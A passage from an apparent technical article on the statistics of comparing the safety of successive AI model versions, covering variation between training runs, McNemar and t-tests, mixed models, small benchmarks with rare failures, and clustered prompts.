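The table holds s at 0.4 throughout, which makes the second row look better than it should. Two models from the same pretraining run tend to fail on the same prompts, so their differentials vary less and the standard error is smaller. The size of this effect depends on how many responses the developer collects per prompt. Chang and colleagues' figures for the spread across prompts imply that, with one response per prompt, s is about 0.56 for two full reruns and 0.52 for two post-training runs. When 20 responses per prompt are averaged, s falls to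 about 0.24 and 0.13. At 1,000 prompts, the actual size is then just under 80% in both cases, because the luck is smaller when only post-training changes, but so is the standard error.

### What the estimates of τ leave open

All 150 models had one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues also tested twelve models at each of two smaller sizes. Mean vulnerability ranged from 74.6% to 80.5% with 150 million parameters, from 63.5% to 77.5% with 300 million, and from 46.2% to 51.9% with a billion. The range was widest at the middle size rather than shrinking steadily as the models grew, and three sizes this small are a weak basis for predicting the range in commercial models. τ remains uncertain at that scale because repeating the pretraining of a large model is so expensive.

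The judge, WildGuard, is another source of doubt because it often misclassified refusals as compliance. It put the average vulnerability at 52.8%, while an audit by two of the researchers implied 27.8%. If a more accurate judge reduced the variation between runs by the same proportion, τ for a full rerun would be about 2.6 points instead of 4.9. With s still at 0.4, the actual sizes would be 10%, 39% and 76%. The larger τ still applies to a developer who uses WildGuard, because the test then compares WildGuard's verdicts rather than the models' true vulnerability.

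Results were similar with a second judge, Qwen3Guard. Its scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points from the pretraining run and 1.8 from the post-training seed, or 3.0 combined. Scores varied more on harmless prompts, where they measure how often a model refuses without good reason. On these prompts, a single model's score differed from its recipe's average by 4.51 points.

Scores also vary more by chance near 50% than near 0% or 100%, and commercial models usually fail far less often than these small ones. In the 1,000-prompt example from the first section, the failure rates were 3.0% and 4.2%, and the standard error of the difference was 0.56 points. A τ of 4.9 points would be far too large for such models, but even half a point would raise the actual size to 14%, and a full point to 34%. Low failure rates reduce the standard error as well as τ, so they do not remove the problem.

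### When one run is enough

Some changes to a training procedure have effects much larger than the variation between runs. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with the same number from other public sources. Mean vulnerability, as scored by the judge, fell from 49% to 25%. This 24-point drop is about eight times the τ for post-training, so a single run of each version would have been enough to show the direction of the change.

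In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. They list a single training seed, 42. When they added harmless counterparts of harmful prompts to the training data, wrongful refusals fell sharply, from 32.9% to 4.2% of 1,539 harmless prompts. Correct refusals fell slightly, from 91.9% to 87.7% of 1,539 harmful prompts, which they describe as a small but real drawback of the method.

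The two trained models almost certainly differ on the harmful prompts, since the gap is 4.2 points and its standard error is about 1.1 points without pairing. But the claim is about the training data, so random variation in post-training also matters. If that variation were as large here as in the billion-parameter models, τ would be 3.0 points and the total standard deviation would be 3.2. The fall of 4.2 points would then be only 1.3 standard deviations from zero, which is not significant, while the fall of 28.8 points in wrongful refusals would be about nine. The real τ for this model is unknown and may well be smaller, since refusal rates near 90% leave less room for variation. Without a second run, the data can't show how much of the 4.2-point fall is due to the method rather than to seed 42.

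### Prompts chosen to defeat the predecessor

Prompts collected by attacking the predecessor favour any successor that differs from it, even one that is no safer, and the size of this advantage can be estimated from measurements by Chang and colleagues. For each model, they selected the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked best against it. They used half of the responses to choose the prompts and the other half to score the model, so that the same lucky responses could not affect both the selection and the score.

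On the prompts selected against one model, a second model from the same pretraining run was 99.4% as vulnerable as the first, while a model from a different pretraining run on the same data was only 93.1% as vulnerable. A developer who retrained from scratch without changing anything would therefore see an apparent improvement of about 7% on these prompts. If the first model failed on 90% of 1,000 such prompts, the retrained model would fail on about 84%, and the difference would usually be significant in a paired test.

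The bias always favours the successor, whereas luck can shift δ in either direction. The successor also has weaknesses of its own. Of 91 attack templates, the one most effective against the first model was also the most effective against the second in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data.

### Versions released in a series

Rolling windows create dependence between neighbouring loss differentials. This does not occur on a static benchmark, because nobody retrains the two models between prompts. A similar dependence can appear when a developer releases a series of versions and scores each on new prompts. Suppose a company maintains two lines of models with the same expected safety over repeated runs. Every month it post-trains a new version of each and tests both on 1,000 fresh prompts. Every six months it also pretrains a new base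 model for each line. After two years, it has 24 monthly averages of the loss differential and applies the Diebold-Mariano test to them.

The chance variation from a pretraining run now lasts for six months. With the standard deviations from Chang and colleagues and s = 0.4, the variance of a monthly average is 25 squared percentage points, of which 14.6 come from the two pretraining runs, 8.8 from post-training and 1.6 from the choice of prompts. Two months that share base models have the pretraining component in common, so their correlation is 14.6/25, or 0.58. Months with different base models are uncorrelated.

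Over two years the company draws the pretraining part only four times, so the variance of the overall average is

14.6/4 + (8.8 + 1.6)/24 = 4.1

A test that omits autocovariances would estimate it at about 1, and the test's actual size would be about a third instead of the nominal 5%. If the company pooled all 24,000 prompts and treated them as independent, the actual size would be about 80%.

This case is easier to correct than a single comparison because the data include several draws of training luck. The company could apply Ibragimov and Müller's block test, with one block per six-month period. The test would hold its size if the four block averages are normally distributed, but its critical value of 3.18 gives it low power. It also assumes that successive base models come from independent training runs. If a company builds each base model by continuing to train the last, the luck persists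 for longer, and even four averages may be too many to treat as independent.

Consecutive release tests in a single line of models are also dependent because they share a version, which is the successor in one test and the predecessor in the next. If that version is unusually safe by luck, it compares well with its predecessor and makes its successor look worse. When every version is an independent run of an unchanged procedure, the true differences in two consecutive tests have a correlation of −0.5. A significant improvement that came from luck is therefore likely to be followed by an apparent regression, although the developer has changed nothing.

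## How can a developer test a training procedure rather than one trained model?

To test a training procedure, a developer has to train several models with it, because testing one model on more prompts doesn't measure the variation between training runs. The unit of observation is therefore the training run, so six runs give six observations no matter how many prompts each model answers.

### Several runs per procedure

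In the simplest valid design, the developer independently trains k models with the old procedure and k with the new one. Every model answers the same prompts, and the developer averages each model's losses. An ordinary two-sample t-test with 2k − 2 degrees of freedom compares the two groups of averages. If these averages are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the test holds its nominal size on that benchmark. Large variation between runs doesn't distort the size, because the test estimates that variation from the data.

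If a developer runs each procedure three times, and the spread between runs is the 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues measured in small language models, the mean of three runs has a standard error of 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points. The difference between two such means has a standard error of √2 × 1.99, or 2.81 points. With four degrees of freedom, the critical value is 2.78, so only a gap above about 7.8 points is significant.

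In practice the developer has to estimate the spread from the same six models. That estimate is rough, so the gap needed for significance would vary between experiments, falling between 3.3 and 12 points in 90% of them. The true difference would have to be almost 11 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

The next table shows how the typical gap needed for significance shrinks as the number of runs grows. The last column assumes that both procedures start from the same pretrained model, so only post-training varies, with a spread of 2.1 points.

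| Runs per procedure | Degrees of freedom | Critical value | Gap needed, full reruns | Gap needed, post-training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.30 | 14.8 points | 9.0 points |
| 3 | 4 | 2.78 | 7.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 8 | 2.31 | 5.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 18 | 2.10 | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 38 | 2.02 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

These figures leave out the noise from a limited number of prompts. Write σ for the spread between runs and s for the standard deviation of the loss differential across prompts for one pair of models. If the two procedures find the same prompts difficult, the variance of the difference between the two group means is

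2σ²/k + s²/(kn)

where n is the number of prompts. More runs reduce both terms, but more prompts reduce only the second. With three full reruns and s = 0.4, the gap needed is 10.1 points with 100 prompts and 8.1 with 1,000, and no number of prompts brings it below 7.8.

If one procedure's results vary more than the other's, Welch's t-test is safer. With equal numbers of runs, it uses the same statistic as the standard t-test but fewer degrees of freedom. For three runs per procedure, the critical value can be anywhere between 2.78 and 4.30.

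When the two procedures differ only in post-training, a paired design is more sensitive for the same number of pretraining runs. The developer pretrains five base models, post-trains each one with both the old and the new method, and runs a paired t-test on the five differences. Chance variation from pretraining largely cancels within each pair, which lowers the gap needed from 5.0 points to about 3.7. If the new method works better on some base models than on others, the differences vary more and the standard error grows.

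### A mixed model for runs and prompts

The t-test on run averages treats the benchmark's prompts as fixed. A mixed model can also allow for the choice of prompts. It combines fixed effects, which are the differences the developer wants to measure, with random effects, which are draws from a larger population. For the loss of run r of procedure p on prompt i, it can take the form

L_pri = μ + α_p + u_pr + v_i + w_pi + e_pri

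Here α_p is the fixed effect of the procedure, u_pr is the random effect of the training run, and v_i is the difficulty of the prompt. The term w_pi allows for some prompts being harder for every model from one procedure than for models from the other, and e_pri is the remaining noise. The null hypothesis is that α_p is the same for both procedures.

Mixed models for comparing language models often have no term for the training run. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats each model as a fixed effect and the questions as random. This is correct for claims about those particular models, and with two models and unrelated questions it gives the same result as the paired t-test. A developer who wants to compare training procedures has to add u_pr, which in the R package lme4 is a random intercept for each trained model.

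Estimating the variance of u_pr requires at least two runs of one procedure, and preferably several of each. With one run per procedure, α_p and u_pr always appear together, so no method can separate the effect of the procedure from random variation between runs. With few runs, the degrees of freedom also matter. The software Mandujano Reyes recommends uses the Satterthwaite or Kenward-Roger approximation, which gives about four degrees of freedom for three runs per procedure. Using the normal critical value of 1.96 instead would give the test an actual size of about 12%.

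The estimated run variance can also be zero, and the software then goes back to treating the prompts as independent evidence about the procedure. Mandujano Reyes found a similar failure when simulating related questions with pass/fail scores, where the fitted variances were zero although the simulated data contained clustering. With three full reruns per procedure, a spread of 3.44 points and s = 0.4, the estimated run variance would be zero in about 19% of experiments with 100 prompts but in fewer than 1% with 1,000. The t-test on run averages doesn't have this weakness.

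When every model answers every prompt, the mixed model without w_pi normally gives the same result as the t-test. Adding w_pi extends the claim to new prompts of the same kind. In the data from Chang and colleagues, the prompts that were hard differed only slightly more between models trained on different data recipes than between models trained on the same recipe. The correlations in those data imply that w_pi contributes about 0.3 points to the standard error with 1,000 prompts, which is negligible compared with 2.81. The term could matter more for a successor whose safety training targets particular kinds of attack.

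### Tests from the years of cheap training

In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers could train a model in seconds but often had only a few hundred labelled examples, so they split the same data into training and test parts many times. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) measured how often five tests found a difference between equally accurate algorithms in this setting. In one experiment, he weakened the better of two real algorithms until both had the same average accuracy.

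The most popular method at the time was a t-test on the results of many random splits. It had by far the highest rate of false positives because it treated overlapping splits as independent, and adding more splits raised the rate further. Ten-fold cross-validation tests each example exactly once, but the training parts still overlap heavily. A t-test on the ten results had an actual size of up to twice the nominal 5%.

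Dietterich proposed the 5×2 cross-validated t-test instead. The researcher splits the data in half, trains both algorithms on the first half, tests them on the second, and then swaps the halves. This gives two differences in error rate, p₁ and p₂, and a variance estimate

s² = (p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)²

where p̄ is their average. After five random splits, the test statistic is the very first difference divided by the square root of the average s². The researcher compares it with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Using one difference in the numerator looks wasteful, but Dietterich had found that averages over overlapping splits were occasionally far off, which produced false positives.

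Dietterich's 5×2 test had an acceptable size in his experiments, and so did McNemar's test on a single split. He recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that a researcher can run only once and the 5×2 test for those they can run ten times. That advice does not carry over to large benchmarks. His data sets had 300 examples, of which McNemar's test used 100 for testing, so noise from the test examples was probably much larger than the variation from training. He also warned that McNemar's test is suitable only if the variation from training is believed to be small. Even the better tests detected a difference of ten percentage points only about a third of the time.

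Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error* derives the variance that these tests should use. For a t-test on a single split, which is closely related to McNemar's test, the true variance is 1 + τ²/SE² times the assumed variance (in the notation used earlier for AI versions). In the paper's simulations, this test rejected too often at a nominal 10% level.

For repeated splits, they proposed a correction. If the researcher makes J splits with n₁ training and n₂ test examples, and σ̂² is the sample variance of the J results, the usual variance of their average is σ̂²/J. The corrected variance is

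(1/J + n₂/n₁) · σ̂²

The second term doesn't shrink as the number of splits, J, grows, because more splits of the same data add no new data. It approximates ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the results of two splits. In one of Nadeau and Bengio's settings, with 15 splits and a test set one fifth the size of the training set, the correction doubles the standard error. If the approximation is accurate, the uncorrected test at a nominal 10% would have an actual size of about 39%. Nadeau and Bengio called the uncorrected test's size "ridiculously high". With the more common nine-to-one split, the corrected test was close to its nominal size or slightly below, and it had more power than the 5×2 test.

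Later researchers found further weaknesses in the resampling tests. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, studied how strongly a test's result depends on the random split, which can lead two people with the same data to different conclusions. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) compared tests on five real data sets. The t-test on cross-validation results exceeded its nominal 5% false positive rate on four, while a new version of McNemar's test that combines five two-fold splits stayed below 5% on all five. Arratia, Cabaña and colleagues (2025), in *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances*, object that the original 5×2 test uses differences that are not fully independent and trains the algorithms on only half the data.

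This last objection is serious for language models because their behaviour depends on the amount of training data. For each procedure, ten runs on half the data would also take about as much compute as five full runs.

### Cheaper substitutes and what they assume

A developer who already has a predecessor and a successor needs four more full training runs to reach three per procedure. This triples the cost of training, and even then the test can miss a deterioration of several points.

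Rerunning only post-training costs much less, but it doesn't capture the random variation from pretraining. Suppose the two versions have different base models and the developer post-trains each base three times. Models from the same base share the random effects of its pretraining, which gives their scores a correlation of about 0.62 in the data from Chang and colleagues. The correct variance factor is then 1/3 + 0.62/0.38, or about 2, instead of 1/3. A t-test that ignores this correlation has an actual size of about 32% for a claim about the full procedures. If both versions use the same base model, those shared effects cancel and the t-test is valid for post-training on that base. To extend the result to other base models, the developer has to assume that the change in post-training works the same way on them.

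A developer can also save compute by branching off near the end of pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their text refused differently after identical post-training. Such branches capture some of the random variation in pretraining, but they share the first 99% of their text, so a test based on them would probably still reject too often.

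With small proxy models, the developer can repeat the whole procedure many times. This assumes that a change in the procedure has the same effect on a small model as on a large one. There is some evidence that chance variation between runs follows a similar pattern across small sizes. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues compared which prompts broke models from different pretraining runs, and found correlations of 0.78 at 150 million parameters, 0.77 at 300 million and 0.81 at one billion. But this does not show that a new safety method has the same effect at every size, and it may depend on abilities that small models lack.

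The developer can also borrow an estimate of the spread from reruns of an earlier version. If σ is known to be 3.44 points, a comparison with one run per procedure needs a gap of about 9.5 points, before allowing for noise from the prompts. With three runs per procedure, the borrowed estimate lowers the gap needed from 7.8 to 5.5 points, because the developer no longer has to estimate σ from six models. Borrowing assumes that the spread has not changed. If the true spread is one and a half times the borrowed one, the actual size is 19%. The scores of past releases are a poor source for σ because they also reflect deliberate changes, which usually inflate the estimate and make the test reject too rarely.

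### The case for testing only the released model

Users get one specific model, and its failures affect them whether they come from a bad procedure or bad luck. If the successor is five points less safe than its predecessor, the developer has a reason to hold it back, even if the same procedure would on average produce a model as safe as the predecessor. A test of the procedures with three training runs each would usually miss a five-point gap. With enough prompts, the paired test can detect a gap of that size between the two models without any extra training. The money saved on reruns can pay for more prompts and better graders.

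Dietterich illustrated the distinction with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into every instrument, so it should test that classifier. A company that sells an email program with a junk-mail filter ships a learning algorithm, which trains a different filter for each user. Most AI model releases are like the blood-cell instrument. A service that fine-tunes a separate model for each customer is closer to the mail filter, where the average over training runs matters directly to users.

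A developer who tests only the released model can't explain a drop in safety. But they can wait to rerun the training procedure until the paired test finds a difference large enough to be worth explaining.

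## Do the tests hold their size on small benchmarks with few failures?

When both trained models are fixed and the prompts are independent draws, neither serial correlation nor random variation in training can distort a paired test. The remaining risk is that the normal approximation can be poor when failures are rare. This does little harm with pass/fail grading, because the exact McNemar test never exceeds its nominal size and the normal version exceeds it only slightly on average. Graded severity scores are riskier, because a few severe failures can largely determine the average and a small benchmark may contain none of them.

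### Only discordant items count

McNemar's test uses only the discordant prompts, which one version passes and the other fails. Adding 10,000 prompts that both versions pass would not change the p-value. The accuracy of the normal approximation therefore depends on the number of discordant prompts, each of which acts as one coin toss. The approximation is good with 100 discordant prompts and poor with 5, even if the benchmark has 50,000 prompts.

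Near-identical versions produce few discordant items, much as nested regressions produce nearly equal forecasts. If each version fails about 30 of 1,000 prompts and nine-tenths of the failures are shared, about six items are discordant. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports the extreme case, a model compared with itself, using reruns of Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on sets of 18 to 20 items. In each of the eight comparisons, between zero and seven verdicts changed and the exact p-value was 1. In four of the comparisons no verdict changed, which makes the normal statistic 0/0.

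Models with similar scores can disagree often. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a Mistral model and Llama 3 8B had different results on 241 items of a reasoning benchmark, split 121 to 120. The normal approximation is very accurate for these counts, although it would take millions of items to establish which model is better.

### The actual size for a given number of discordant items

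With four discordant items, the most lopsided split is 4 to 0. The normal statistic is then 4/√4 = 2, which is above 1.96, so the test rejects. If the two versions are equally accurate, all four items go the same way with probability 2/16, so the test's actual size is 12.5%. With five items, it is 2/32, or 6.25%. The exact test uses these probabilities as its p-values, so it needs at least six discordant items to reject at the 5% level, and with exactly six, all must go the same way.

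The next table gives the actual size of three versions of the test at a nominal level of 5%. The mid-p version is a compromise between the other two.

| Discordant items | Normal | Exact | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 7.0% | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 16 | 7.7% | 2.1% | 7.7% |
| 21 | 7.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
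| 32 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 6.5% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 3.5% | 5.7% |

The sizes jump around because a split can only change by whole items. In the 1,000-prompt example, which has 32 discordant items, the normal test rejects (p = 0.034) and the exact test narrowly doesn't (p = 0.0501). With 32 discordant items, the normal test's actual size is 5.01%, almost exactly the nominal 5%. The exact test rejects only when the split is at least as uneven as 23 to 9, which has a p-value of 0.020, so its actual size is 2.0%.

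The exact test's guarantee reduces its power. Suppose the true chance that the successor is the version that fails a discordant item is 22/32, as in the example. With 32 discordant items, the exact test detects the deterioration 43% of the time, and the normal test 58%.

### Counting half of the observed split

The exact p-value counts the probability of the observed split in full. When only a few splits are possible, each has a substantial probability, so this makes p-values too large on average. The mid-p version counts only half of the observed split's probability. For an uneven split, the two-sided formula is

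mid-p = exact p − C(m, b)/2^m

where m is the number of discordant items, b is the number that only the successor fails, and C(m, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of m. In the example this gives 0.0501 − 0.0150 = 0.035, close to the normal test's 0.034.

The mid-p test's actual size can exceed 5%, as the table shows. But those figures assume a fixed number of discordant items, and in repeated use that number varies. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the actual size with this variation included. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, using every possible outcome instead of simulations. The last column of the next table is the average number of pairs needed for 80% power when the true difference is 25 percentage points.

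| Version of the test | Average size | Largest size | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 5.37% | 42 |
| Normal with continuity correction | 1.9% | 3.57% | 50 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | 43 |

The exact unconditional test covers every possible table of results, including those with different numbers of discordant items, and uses the least favourable probability of discordance. It is much harder to compute than the mid-p test and hardly better.

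The normal test has a size of 12.5% when exactly four items are discordant, but its overall size is never more than 5.37% because a benchmark that averages four discordant items often produces three or fewer, and the normal test can't reject then. If the benchmark is large and the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of four, the overall sizes are 4.1% for the normal test, 1.7% for mid-p and 0.5% for the exact test. With a mean of ten, they are 4.3%, 4.1% and 2.2%.

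A developer who runs hundreds of comparisons will see false alarms at roughly these average rates. But a developer looking at one comparison can see how many discordant items it has. If there are four and all go against the successor, the normal p-value of 0.046 is misleading, because all four would favor the same model by chance in one in eight comparisons with four discordant items.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test because it is so conservative. They concede that their averages give scenarios with probabilities near 0 or 1 more weight than such cases have in practice. That weighting suits safety benchmarks, where failure rates are usually low. The case against the exact test is also stronger for safety because missing a deterioration usually does more harm than raising a false alarm. OpenAI's use of the exact test guards against false alarms but makes real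 regressions harder to find.

The continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute difference |b − c|, approximates the exact test and has the same drawback. It is still used, for example in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), to compare models on the same sentence pairs. In the 1,000-prompt example, the corrected test gives a p-value of 0.052.

### Simulations with AI benchmark data

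Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran similar comparisons on data that resemble AI evaluations. Some were synthetic, with pass rates from 2% to 98% and varying agreement between the models. The rest were small samples of real models' results on public benchmarks. To make the null hypothesis true for the real data, Arawjo randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item. The table gives the tests' actual size at a nominal 5% for pass/fail scores.

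| Test | Synthetic, 20 items | Synthetic, 50 items | Synthetic, 100 items | Real, 20 items | Real, 50 items | Real, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Mid-p McNemar | 0.9% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Paired t-test | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Bayesian test | 2.1% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 7.5% |

The paired t-test has the best size overall. On synthetic data it also has the most power of the three tests, at 36.9% against 33.2% for mid-p and 28.4% for the exact test. Arawjo still recommends mid-p for pass/fail scores, partly because it agrees with the recommended confidence interval more often than the closest alternative, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The differences between the t-test and mid-p are small enough that either is defensible.

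In some settings the estimated size was higher than the average, reaching 7.7% for mid-p and 8.3% for the paired t-test on synthetic data. But each setting had only 300 simulated comparisons, and the exact test reached 5.3% in one setting even though its true size can't exceed 5%. At least part of the excess in these worst cases is therefore simulation noise.

### Why confidence intervals fail first

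These results seem to conflict with a well-known warning. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that intervals based on the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation, are much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

In their first experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

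The main weakness is at pass rates near 0% and 100%. The usual standard error for a pass rate p̂ is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is zero if the model never fails. GPT-5.3 Instant passed every extremism prompt on a set of probably 53, so the usual 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error implied by each candidate failure rate instead of the observed one. For this result, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 6.8%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, whose upper limit is 6.6%.

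For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues drew the two models' accuracies independently and made their answers correlated, usually positively. The usual paired intervals again contained the true difference far too rarely on small benchmarks, and Bayesian intervals did much better. However, two accuracies drawn independently are almost never equal, so this experiment doesn't measure the size of a test of equal accuracy. When they set the accuracies equal in an appendix, the usual and Bayesian paired intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian intervals began to do better as the true difference grew.

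If two versions get the same verdict on every prompt, the usual interval for the difference shrinks to the single point zero. This causes no false rejections when the versions are equally safe, but the interval misses the true difference if they differ at all. Arawjo's simulations of pass/fail comparisons illustrate this with a bootstrap interval, which is computed by resampling the items many times. The interval contained the true difference only 78% of the time on average, but the corresponding false rejection rate was 2.3%.

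A developer who wants to know how much worse the successor might be does need a better interval. Arawjo prefers one by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary item to each of the two discordant counts before applying the usual formula. With no discordant items among 100 prompts, it runs from −2.7 to +2.7 percentage points instead of shrinking to a single point. In the 1,000-prompt example, it puts the rise in the failure rate between 0.06 and 2.3 points. Its coverage was at least 90% in every setting, and it was much faster than the Bayesian paired interval, which Arawjo found to deteriorate beyond about 125 items. That is probably because the Bayesian method draws 10,000 candidate values at random from the prior, and fewer of them fit closely enough to be useful as the data grow.

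### Rare, severe failures in graded scores

Under the null hypothesis, a pass/fail differential is symmetric because +1 and −1 are equally likely. Differentials between graded scores can average zero without being symmetric, and then the usual tests can reject a true null hypothesis far too often. The clearest evidence of this over-rejection comes from forecasts that give a range instead of a single number.

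Suppose two forecasters each issue a 99% interval for tomorrow's electricity price. The standard interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the price falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance by which the interval missed, where α is the intended miss rate, so for a 99% interval it is 200 times the distance. On a day when neither interval misses, the scores differ only by the difference in width, which was known in advance and favours the narrower interval. The number of misses is therefore the effective sample size, as *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) points out.

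If no miss occurs, every differential favours the narrower forecast by a similar amount. The average differential is then clearly different from zero and the estimated variance is tiny, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic is huge. The test rejects equal accuracy in favour of the narrower forecast, even if occasional misses make that forecast no better on average. A few misses in the sample reduce the problem, but if there are fewer than expected, the variance estimate is still too low.

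Coelho simulated pairs of forecasts with equal expected scores over 250 periods, running each design 1,000 times. The table shows how often two-sided tests at a nominal 5% favoured the narrower forecast, which should happen 2.5% of the time. Bootstrap-t compares the statistic with its distribution in resampled data.

| Outcomes | Interval | Expected misses | Diebold-Mariano | 1997 correction | Fixed-smoothing | Bootstrap-t |
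|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 69 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Normal | 95% | 24 | 6.3% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Normal | 99% | 7 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| Heavy-tailed | 80% | 64 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Heavy-tailed | 95% | 18 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Heavy-tailed | 99% | 4 | 18.6% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 6.4% |

The Diebold-Mariano test favoured the narrower forecast at more than twice the nominal rate in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses. The Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold correction and fixed-smoothing critical values hardly help, because they address noise in the variance estimate and not skewness.

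Coelho also proves that high power can't explain these rejections. When the expected number of misses is 0.1, a test that wrongly favours the narrower forecast at most 2.5% of the time can favour it in at most about 12% of samples, even when that forecast is better. The Diebold-Mariano test favours it in about 90% of samples, whichever forecast is better.

The analogy with AI versions is limited. A harmless response normally has a severity of zero, so most differentials are zero and don't steadily favor one version. If both versions have the same mix of mild and severe failures, as is probably usual for a minor update, the differential is roughly symmetric and the problem is small.

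The analogy does hold when a successor replaces frequent mild failures with rare severe ones. Suppose the predecessor fails on 10% of prompts with a severity of 1, while the successor fails on 1% with a severity of 10. Both have an expected loss of 0.1, so the null hypothesis is true. With 100 prompts, the successor has a 37% chance of no failures, and in almost all of those cases the test rejects the null hypothesis in its favour. Overall, the test falsely rejects in the successor's favour about 36% of the time with 100 prompts, 9% with 250 and 6% with 1,000, against a nominal 2.5%. False rejections in the predecessor's favour stay below 1%.

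Bootstrap-t doesn't solve this problem if the sample contains no severe failures, because resampling can't produce a failure that isn't in the sample. Coelho also constructs a test whose size guarantee holds for any distribution, provided the range of possible differentials is known in advance, as it is for a severity scale from 0 to 10. In his simulations, this test needed two to three times as many observations as the Diebold-Mariano test to reach the same power.

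A developer can also count severe failures separately and apply McNemar's test to them, which restores the correct size. But in the example with 250 prompts, the successor would produce only two or three severe failures on average, and the exact test needs at least six discordant items to reject.

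## What happens when prompts are related, outputs are random and an AI model grades them?

The calculations so far assumed that prompts are independent and that each version gives one answer per prompt, which is graded correctly. Safety benchmarks often break all three assumptions. Related prompts and repeated answers to the same prompt carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so a test that treats them as independent rejects a true null hypothesis too often. A grader whose errors differ between the two versions creates a spurious difference, and adding prompts makes that difference look more certain.

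### Requests combined with templates

Developers often build a large safety set from a few harmful requests. They put each request into several attack templates, such as a role-play or a fake emergency, and may translate the results. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, evaluates models on such sets and points out that all prompts built from one request share its content.

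If a successor has become better at resisting role-play, it will probably improve on most of the requests in the role-play template at once. The loss differentials in that cluster are then correlated. Suppose n prompts form equal clusters of m, each differential has variance σ², and any two in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

Var(d̄) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With clusters of 13 and ρ = 0.2, it equals 3.4, so the usual standard error is too small by a factor of √3.4, or 1.84. A nominal 5% test then rejects a true null hypothesis about 29% of the time. The table gives the actual size for other values.

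| Prompts per cluster | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 14% | 26% |
| 13 | 12% | 29% | 46% |
| 50 | 29% | 55% | 70% |

In the 1,000-prompt example, adjusting for clusters of 13 prompts with ρ = 0.2 would reduce McNemar's statistic from 2.12 to 1.15 and raise the p-value from 0.034 to 0.25. The exact McNemar test doesn't solve this problem, because it also assumes that the discordant prompts are independent. If the successor does worse on all six of six discordant prompts, the exact p-value is 0.03. But if all six contain the same request, they may provide little more evidence than one prompt.

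### The clustered standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard remedy from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. The developer adds up the deviations d_i − d̄ within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and sums the squares:

SE = (1/n) · √[Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (d_i − d̄))²]

Unrelated deviations within a cluster mostly cancel, leaving the standard error close to the usual one, while deviations that share a sign add up and increase it. The formula requires no estimate of ρ and allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, as long as the clusters are independent.

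Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks. The clustered errors were 1.10 times as large as the ordinary ones on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which both ask several questions about each passage of text. They were 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages. When the ratio is 3.05, a nominal 5% test that uses the ordinary standard error has an actual size of about 52%.

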